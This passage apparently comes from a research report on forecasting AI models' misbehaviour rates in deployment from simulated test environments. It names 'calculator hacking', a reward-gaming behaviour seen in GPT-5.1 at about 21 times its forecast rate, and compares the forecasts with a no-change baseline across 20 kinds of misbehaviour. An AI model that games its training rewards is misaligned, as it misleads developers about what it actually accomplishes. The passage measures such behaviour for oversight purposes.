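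The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the rewards in training that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The large errors seem to have come mostly from differences between the test environment and the real service, especially in how tools behaved, and less from changes in what users asked. The researchers estimate that their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if they had tested on a perfect copy of the service.

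Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, about what chance would give. But many rates had hardly changed, which favours the assumption of no change. Of the 20 rates, 11 changed by at least half, and the simulation was closer for eight of those. The numbers are small, but developers most need a forecast when rates change, because they would otherwise expect the new model to misbehave about as often as the previous one.
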